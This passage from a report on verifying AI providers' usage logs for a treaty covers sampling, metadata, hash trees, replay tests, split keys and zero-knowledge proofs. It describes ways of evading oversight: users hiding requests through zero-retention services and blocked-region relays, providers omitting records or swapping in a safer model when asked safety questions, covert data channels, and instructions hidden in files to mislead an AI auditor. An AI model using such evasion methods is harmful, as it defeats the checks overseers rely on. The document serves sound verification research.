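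This is true for any log much larger than the sample. Rarer violations require larger samples. If one record in a million showed a violation, the inspector would have to read about 3 million records. Anthropic's three incidents involved six test runs out of 141,006. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of including any of the six, so it was important that Anthropic searched the whole collection.

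The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they read. If they recognised only half, they would need about 60,000 records. A violation may also be hard to recognise from a single record. Anthropic describes a buyer for Russian government and defence customers whose requests for prices and suppliers each looked mundane. In such cases, inspectors would do better to choose accounts at random and read everything each had sent.

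A bigger problem is that the missing records are not a random sample. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 break a rule, and stores 6 million. If the violations are spread evenly, the stored records contain 600 of them, or one in every 10,000 conversations, and a random sample of 30,000 stored conversations will probably include at least one. But if violators prefer channels where the provider stores nothing, the stored records might contain only 10 violations, and a sample of the same size would have about a 5 per cent chance of including one.

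The inspector would get a clean result in the second case even though the number of violations was the same. The result would be accurate for the 6 million stored conversations, but the inspector would learn almost nothing from it about the other 4 million. A larger sample would not help, because even an inspector who read the entire log would miss 990 of the 1,000 violations.

There is evidence that some users choose unlogged channels. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. Many of them were virologists with links to civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

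According to Anthropic, the platform used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service "to hide content" and sent its traffic through the United States to avoid regional blocks. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through companies with ZDR. The operator also changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

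Anthropic had a reason to highlight this case, because it was defending its own retention rule against customers who disliked the rule. It also says that the scientists may not have intended harm. Even so, the case shows the problem with sampling, since an inspector who had sampled only stored conversations would have missed whatever the scientists sent through ZDR services.

A search that starts from other evidence can find more than a random sample would. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. An inspector could similarly search for activity linked to a list of suspect institutions and report what share of each institution's traffic had been stored.

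### What inspectors can learn without the text

When the text is gone, other records may remain. Each of them can answer some questions.

| Record | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Billing data | Which account paid, how much and when | What the account used the model for |
| Token counts | The amount and timing of use, and the balance between input and output | The subject |
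| Classifier scores | That software suspected a particular kind of misuse | Whether the software was right, or whether it missed something |
| Account records | Sign-in addresses, payment details and the model version | Who was really using a fake or stolen account |
| Network traffic | That a device contacted a provider, and sometimes the likely topic | The words, or any use of a model on the device itself |

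Token counts and timing can reveal a lot about how a model was used. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic recorded several operations per second for sustained periods, too fast for a person to have typed them. The attackers also put far more text into the model than they got out, which Anthropic took as further evidence that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for people to read. But a law firm that used an agent to summarise its archive might produce the same pattern, so an inspector would need other evidence that the data was stolen.

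The model version can help an inspector judge how serious a case is. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers had limited this work to its weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. After reading the exchanges, the company concluded that Claude had given only limited help. An inspector who had only the model names could at least have ruled out help from the most capable models.

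Metadata can also connect accounts that appear unrelated. The company uses it to identify networks of accounts that resell access to Claude. Anthropic linked the relay behind the orthopoxvirus application to a group of accounts it had already banned, because their operators signed in through the same proxy servers. It could then treat the accounts as one operation instead of banning them one at a time.

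But account records can identify the wrong person. When attackers steal a company's API key, the provider's records list the attackers' requests under the company's account. The political hacker rotated stolen keys so that the requests would blend in with the owners' normal traffic. An inspector who relied on account names might accuse the victim. If customers go through a reseller, the records may identify only the reseller, and the orthopoxvirus relay had more than a dozen unrelated customers.

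A conversation with a low classifier score may still be harmful. Anthropic designed its biological classifier mainly to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, so it let through most of the work of two researchers who were studying or redesigning toxins. That work could lead to either medicines or poisons. In another case, a company ran dating apps on which Claude secretly played thousands of the people users were talking to. The company's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, so the fraud was not visible in any single exchange.

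Network traffic can reveal something about a conversation without being decrypted. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tested whether software could use these patterns to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from a mix that included 11,716 unrelated questions. They ran the test on 28 models.

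The software was highly accurate for most of the models. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, then on 17 of the models the software could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations with no false alarms.

The estimate is less certain than it seems. Even if the software had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 4,000. At that rate, it would wrongly flag two or three of every 10,000 innocent conversations. Since it would also usually miss the one about money laundering, most of its flags would be wrong.

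An inspector would also need to choose the topic in advance, train the software for each model and record the traffic as it passed. The method therefore could not be used on last month's conversations unless somebody had recorded the traffic at the time. Some providers have introduced countermeasures, such as adding random padding, but none of the three types that McDonald and Bar Or tested gave complete protection. McDonald and Bar Or present the technique as a threat to people such as political dissidents. In the EU, a plan to record everybody's traffic would face the same legal limits that apply to phone records. At best, an inspector could use the method to decide which suspects to investigate further.

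### What storing all the text would cost

Cost is not the main reason text disappears. On 28 October 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that the APIs for its own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is about 46 trillion tokens a day. At an assumed 4 bytes per token, 30 days of text would take about 5.5 million gigabytes.

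The list price of ordinary cloud storage is about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month. At that price, a rolling 30-day log would cost about $127,000 a month, or $1.5 million a year. Google would presumably pay less to store the log in its own data centres.

The APIs handle only part of Google's traffic. In May, Pichai (2026, *I/O 2026*) said that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products. The table below gives the estimated yearly cost of storing them.

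| Text stored | Last 30 days | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Google's APIs, October 2026 volume | $1.5 million | $37 million |
| All Google products, May 2026 volume | $3.5 million | $85 million |

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected the company to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on infrastructure and other capital investment in 2026. Even the largest figure in the table is less than 0.05 per cent of that spending. Storing a million tokens for a month would cost about a hundredth of a cent, or about 0.005 per cent of the price if a customer paid $2 for them. This is consistent with Baker and colleagues' estimate of the cost of storage.

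These figures are rough. They may overstate the amount of text, because an agent often resends the whole conversation with each request and the provider could store the repeated parts once. But they leave out backups, search indexes and security, as well as the original images and videos, which would cost much more to store than text. A picture that counts as 1,000 tokens might take up a megabyte, about 250 times as much as 1,000 tokens of text.

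Searching the text could cost far more than storing it. If a small AI model could process a million tokens for 10 cents, checking 30 days of traffic through Google's APIs would cost about $138 million, roughly a thousand times the monthly storage bill. Inspectors could reduce this cost by first using account records to select suspects or searching for keywords.

A large provider could therefore easily afford to keep all its text for two years. The binding limits are privacy law and contracts.

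## Technical ways to check usage without reading every conversation

A treaty organisation may be able to learn reliable facts about an AI provider's chats without reading them. Researchers have proposed several ways for a provider to prove facts about its log without revealing the text. Most of these methods still require someone to store the text, sometimes only for minutes.

### Commitments and hash trees

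A provider can commit to a whole day's log with one short string. Suppose the log has four records. The provider's software adds a secret salt to each record and hashes the results to get A, B, C and D. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get the root, the short string that the provider sends to Vienna that evening.

Six months later, the organisation asks to see the third record. The provider hands over the record, its salt and two hashes, D and AB. The inspector hashes the record with its salt to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the root, this is the record that the provider committed to that evening. If the provider had changed one word since then, the result would be different. The inspector learns nothing about the contents of the other three records.

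The method works for very large logs because each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. To open one record out of a billion, the provider needs to supply only 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data. Web browsers rely on public logs with this structure to detect fraudulent website certificates.

A provider that deleted the third record after 30 days can still show that C was in the tree. This proves that a record existed, but nobody can recover the text from C, so the inspector could not tell whether the record was a question about anthrax or a request for a birthday poem.

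Hash trees are more useful when someone other than the provider keeps the text. If a customer keeps its own log, the provider needs to store only the root hash to detect if a conversation has been swapped. The legal status of such hashes is unsettled, but they reveal far less than a log.

A commitment also doesn't show that a record was true when the provider committed to it. A dishonest provider could invent a harmless conversation, commit to it and leave out the real one.

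### Re-running a sample of requests

An inspector can test whether a record is genuine by running the request again. The provider first commits to its log, and the inspector then picks records at random. The provider loads those records, the model and its settings into a machine that both sides trust. The machine checks whether the model would have given the recorded answer. Harack and colleagues stress that the inspector should choose only after the provider has committed, because the provider then cannot alter the chosen records.

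Even an honest provider's answers may not match exactly. Computers round the results of calculations with fractions, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total slightly. That order can depend on how many other requests the chip is processing. In one experiment, engineers ran the same prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model, with deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers.

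Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a test that tolerates these differences. The inspector's machine feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than writing a new answer. At each position, it works out which token it would have chosen with the same random seed. It then calculates a score:

score = (rating of the inspector's token + T × its noise) − (rating of the provider's token + T × its noise)

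The ratings come from the model, the seed determines the noise, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If both sides chose the same token, the score is zero. Rounding errors usually change the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so they produce small scores. A different model produces larger scores and more that are above zero, which the inspector can detect by averaging the scores of many tokens.

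Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens in each set-up. When the provider was honest, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. They also tested a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which a provider might secretly use to save money. The test distinguished this model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Some subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

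The test was weaker when the honest results came from several types of chip. For one model, the basic version of the test could not reliably detect a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Accuracy recovered when the inspector used the same hardware and software as the provider.

A provider can make the check faster by saving a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. The table compares two such methods with the token test, using measurements by Karvonen and colleagues, who developed two of the three methods. Their comparison with TOPLOC, an earlier method from another team, is therefore not independent.

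| Method | What the provider saves | Tokens needed to detect the 4-bit model | Extra storage in the hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The answer and the random seed | About 300 | None |
| Activation-DiFR | A compressed summary of internal values | 2 to 4 | 7.25 bytes per token |
| TOPLOC | The 128 largest values in the last layer | Relatively few | 32 bytes per token |

The methods that use internal values can show an inspector that a model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write any text, run it through the right model and save a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR is harder to fool because the seed leaves almost no choice about which token comes next.

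### False alarms and exact replay

Karvonen and colleagues set their test to wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest batches when they measured its accuracy. At that rate, an inspector who checked 10,000 batches from an honest provider would get about 100 false alarms. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating. But cheating becomes much safer if a provider can dismiss any mismatch as a fault.

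Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that providers could avoid most of this problem by making the replay exact. They would need to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how they divided the model between chips, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes during normal operation. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on Qwen3 4B, a small model, but the software is not yet optimised for speed.

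Baker and colleagues suggest using whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition does not affect the total. Chips also make random errors, but the studies they cite found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of operation. An inspector could repeat the calculation whenever a result looked wrong.

An inspector can rerun a provider's code, get exactly the same answers and still miss deception. Baker and colleagues describe a provider whose code secretly switches to a safer model whenever somebody asks a safety-related question. Rerunning that code would not reveal the switch, so somebody would also have to examine the code.

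A match shows which model produced an answer but not whether the purpose was allowed, because a security tester and a criminal can send the same request, as in the earlier example. Re-running a sample gives the inspector confidence that the text is genuine, which makes it worth screening for forbidden uses.

### Three designs for an inspection system

The three verification reports combine these methods in different ways. The main differences concern where the text goes.

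| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody keeps | Prompts, answers and any intermediate results needed for the check | Commitments and the data behind them | Hashes of all network traffic, and the traffic itself |
| Where the text stays | With the provider or the data's owner | With the provider, until a selected part goes to a neutral data centre | In the provider's data centre |
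| For how long | Perhaps only days | Until the check | As long as the inspector may ask for it |
| Who examines the text | Software on secured chips | Software in the neutral data centre | Software on isolated machines in the provider's building |
| Main weakness | Current chips are probably not secure enough | No publicly known way to secure such a data centre fully | Engineers have not built or attacked the whole system |

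Baker and colleagues deal most directly with ZDR, which they mention as an obstacle to storing prompts. They list five ways to reduce the conflict:

- exempt customers that use only small amounts of data
- let customers store their own data and produce it when asked
- store data for only a short period
- encrypt the data and keep it in the owner's country
- store only a small random sample

The exemption for small customers suits rules about large-scale use, but it would let a small weapons project go unchecked. The random sample is a better compromise. The provider would send the inspector a hash of every request, the inspector would pick some without seeing any text, and the provider would delete the rest. If the inspector picks while the model is running, the provider could still cheat by generating several versions of an answer and using one the inspector did not select.

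The neutral data centre in Harack and colleagues' design would sit in a country allied to neither side. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' agreement, and each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines in an emergency. A government might accept this more readily than inspectors in its own buildings. But the conversation text would have to be sent to the centre, which for a European provider would probably count as a transfer under the GDPR. If the centre is cut off from outside networks, checks may also be delayed, so a forbidden use could continue before anyone noticed.

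Cankaya's design leaves the text with the provider. Small devices called network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers, and send the inspector only the hashes. The provider keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which requests. When the inspector picks some hashes, the provider feeds the matching traffic into at least three separate groups of computers in its own building. The provider, the inspector and a third party each trust a different group.

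Each group checks the hashes, re-runs the request and screens the text for forbidden uses. A result leaves the building only if all the groups agree, and it normally contains little more than the hashes that passed. Neither government has to trust chips made by the other, but both have to trust simple parts such as glass fibre splitters, which they can examine under a microscope. A malicious computer could still leak one bit of information by causing a disagreement, so the parties would limit the number of faults.

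Cankaya presents this design as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Nobody yet knows how much of a real AI data centre's traffic a provider could fully explain. The design requires the provider to keep every customer's traffic, so it conflicts with ZDR more than Baker and colleagues' sampling scheme does.

### How a provider could leave records out

A hash tree contains only what the provider puts in it. A provider that wanted to hide a request could run it on a server that writes no log.

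Cankaya's taps make this harder because they record all traffic, including that from a server with no log. If the inspector picked a hash that the provider could not explain, the provider would fail the check. But the taps cover only declared servers, and a provider might smuggle data past them by means such as radio or power lines. Cankaya thinks it much more realistic to keep these hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them.

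A limit of one kilobit per second would stop anyone from smuggling out a large model, but it might not stop a small weapons project. At 4 bytes per token, that rate carries about 31 tokens a second, or 2.7 million a day. A team that also had some hidden computing time on the servers could hold a great many conversations through such a channel.

Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared work with the power the chips use. This could reveal a large hidden operation. However, a chip may use anywhere from below 1 to around 90 per cent of its computing capacity, depending on the work, so a few thousand extra requests would fall within the margin of error.

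Baker and colleagues also describe chips that would sign a certificate for each job and keep a count that nobody could reduce, so the provider could not delete a certificate unnoticed. These chips would need far better security than today's, and the researchers calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A provider could make checking easier by giving each customer a receipt for every request, with the hashes needed to find the request in the tree. An inspector could then send requests from ordinary accounts and check whether they appeared in the tree. If the provider left out 1 per cent of requests at random, 300 such tests would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. But they would not detect a provider that left out only an accomplice's requests, and the accomplice would not report the omission.

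### A classifier that releases only a count

To find out what people asked, an inspector could have software read the log instead of a person. Suppose the treaty organisation and the provider agree on a classifier that detects requests for help making a virus spread more easily. They load it into a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the attestation shows that the approved program is running. The provider feeds in a month's log. The program checks every record against the hash tree, so the provider cannot swap any, and releases a single signed number.

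Existing hardware can nearly do this. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute used similar technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot ran confidential safety tests on AI models and did not search users' conversations.

The count can be hard to interpret when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations break the rule, and the classifier finds 90 of them but also flags one in every 10,000 innocent conversations. The program would report about 1,090. If the classifier actually flagged innocent conversations a tenth more often than the inspector believed, the program would report about 1,100 for a log with no violations at all, so the inspector would learn very little from the count. The program would have to release an alert for each flagged record, perhaps just its hash, so that somebody with legal authority could open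 the record.

A count can also reveal private information. An inspector who could choose any search might ask how many people with a certain name had mentioned a certain illness, and the answer "one" would disclose a medical fact. The provider or a court would need to approve each search and limit how many the inspector could run. Withholding very small counts would protect people better, but an inspector looking for a weapons project needs those counts.

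The inspector may want to keep the classifier secret so that suspects cannot practise evading it. Baker and colleagues think a provider could accept a secret classifier if its output were as short as "pass" or "fail". Users would then have to trust that the classifier checked their text only for what the treaty forbids.

A language model could judge context better than a simple classifier. Cankaya describes a proposal called *Agentic Witnessing*, in which an AI auditor reads private files inside a TEE and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Somebody could try to mislead the auditor by hiding instructions in those files.

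The method also has the weaknesses of TEEs. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's TEEs. A second set of machines could confirm the result.

This method can work with ZDR if the classifier runs while each request is still in memory, as providers' own safety filters do. The provider would then keep the count and delete the text, so again no one could search old conversations for a newly forbidden use.

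### Splitting the decryption key

Someone has to read a flagged conversation before accusing anyone. The provider could encrypt stored conversations and split the key among several parties, so that none of them could open the conversations alone.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. Software picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. It gives the provider the point (1, 11), an Irish court the point (2, 15) and the treaty organisation the point (3, 19), and then erases the line. Many lines pass through any one point, so no party can find the key alone, but any two can find it together. The court and the organisation would calculate the slope as 19 − 15 = 4 and the key as 15 − 2 × 4 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

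A party that reassembled the shared key could read the entire log. To prevent this, the provider can encrypt each conversation with a separate key and encrypt those keys with the shared key. To open one conversation, two parties each use their share to partly decrypt that conversation's key. Combining their results unlocks the conversation without anyone holding the whole shared key.

The parties have to decide how many of them must agree before anyone can read the log. If any two of the three are enough, the court and the treaty organisation can read it without the provider, which may be the suspect. But the provider and the court could also read conversations without telling the treaty organisation. If all three must agree, each has a veto, and a fire that destroys one share makes the log unreadable. Harack and colleagues discuss the same choice for licences that would switch AI chips on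 and off, and note that every location holding a share becomes a security risk.

A split key can also enforce deletion. The parties could use a new key each month and destroy their shares after six months. Once any two had destroyed their shares, the third could no longer read that month's log, even if it had secretly kept its own share.

The provider sees the text before encrypting it, so a dishonest provider could keep a readable copy or encrypt nonsense instead of the real conversation. The inspector could detect nonsense by sending test conversations and later asking the parties holding the split key to decrypt them. Splitting the key does not satisfy zero data retention (ZDR), because the encrypted text is still stored. Some customers might accept it anyway, as they might accept OpenAI's Private Retention. In the EU, a law requiring split-key storage of everyone's conversations would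 still face the courts' objections to general retention.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. For example, it could prove that the model it publicly committed to produced the answer in a committed record, without showing the inspector the model or the conversation.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The provider's software writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations, using whole numbers instead of fractions. It commits to the intermediate values so that the provider cannot change them later. The inspector's software then requests random combinations of these values, and a provider that had cheated anywhere would almost certainly give a wrong answer.

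Much of the work is proving that a long sum is correct. A method called sumcheck does this in rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The inspector's software does little work, but the provider's software has to process every term, which is why proofs are slow to make.

The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. The table shows published results converted to tokens per second on one GPU. The zkLLM figures come from Xia and colleagues. The others come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which also describes FlashProve, a system built by Anthropic.

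| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hides the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 111 | Yes |

The comparison is inexact because the three teams used different GPUs and Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Even so, a provider can now prove that answers came from a model about 30 times larger than zkLLM's, at about 40 times the speed.

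Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as its own software takes to compute it. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million tokens. At that price, it would be far too expensive to prove all of a provider's traffic, but proving a sample of 3,000 such requests would cost only about $190. If every proof succeeded, an inspector could be 95 per cent confident that the provider had misreported less than 0.1 per cent of the requests in its log.

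Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. The proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 megabytes, though one processor core can check each in under a minute. Solberg recommends the current version for auditors of open-weight models.

FlashProve hides the model and needs only about 19 megabytes per request, but by default each proof covers a single token. If a provider cut off the end of an answer, FlashProve would accept the rest as complete. A provider could use this to remove the dangerous part of a reply from its records. Sable proves the whole reply, including the point at which the model stopped.

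The proofs from these systems also cover a whole-number version of the model, which the provider would have to serve to its customers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of cases. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

Solberg's system is meant for customers who already know what they asked. To adapt it for an inspector, designers would have to hide the conversation too. They could then add a second proof that an approved classifier had processed the same hidden text and detected nothing forbidden. The classifier could be much smaller than the main model, so this proof should take less computation. The inspector would not need to trust a TEE, but would still depend on the classifier being accurate and the provider not leaving out records.

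Proofs could work with something very close to zero data retention (ZDR). Every minute, the provider would commit to its latest requests and the inspector would pick a few at random. The provider would produce proofs for those requests within minutes, then delete all the text. Customers would have to accept this short delay before deletion. If an incident came to light a month later, investigators would have nothing to read, because a proof does not contain the conversation.

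### What each method can answer

The table matches each method to the inspector's four questions about purpose, user, amount and incidents. It assumes that the provider has not left records out.

| Method | Purpose | User | Amount | Incident | Text somebody must keep | Works with ZDR? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree | Only if the text survives | Only if the account record survives | Number of records | Shows that surviving text is unaltered | None to commit; the record itself to open it | Yes, and the customer can hold the text | In wide use for other kinds of log |
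| Re-running a sample | No, only which model answered | No | Confirms token counts in the sample | Can reproduce an answer | The sample, until the check | Only if the check follows within minutes or the customer holds the text | Tested on models with up to 30 billion parameters |
| Network taps and isolated machines | Yes, for the sample | If the traffic identifies the account | Total traffic | Yes, while the provider keeps the traffic | All traffic | No | A draft design; some parts exist |
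| Approved classifier in a TEE | A count or alert for chosen categories | Only if the program may release it | Number of flagged requests | No | None for live checks; the full log for later searches | Yes, for live checks | Hardware exists, with known weaknesses |
| Split decryption key | Yes, after a joint decision | Yes, if the record names the account | Yes | Yes | All text, encrypted | No | Old and reliable technique, but new to AI logs |
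| Zero-knowledge proof | Only with an added proof about a classifier | Only if the proof covers account data | Can prove token counts | No | The sample, until the proof is ready | Nearly, with a delay of minutes | Working prototypes for open-weight models |
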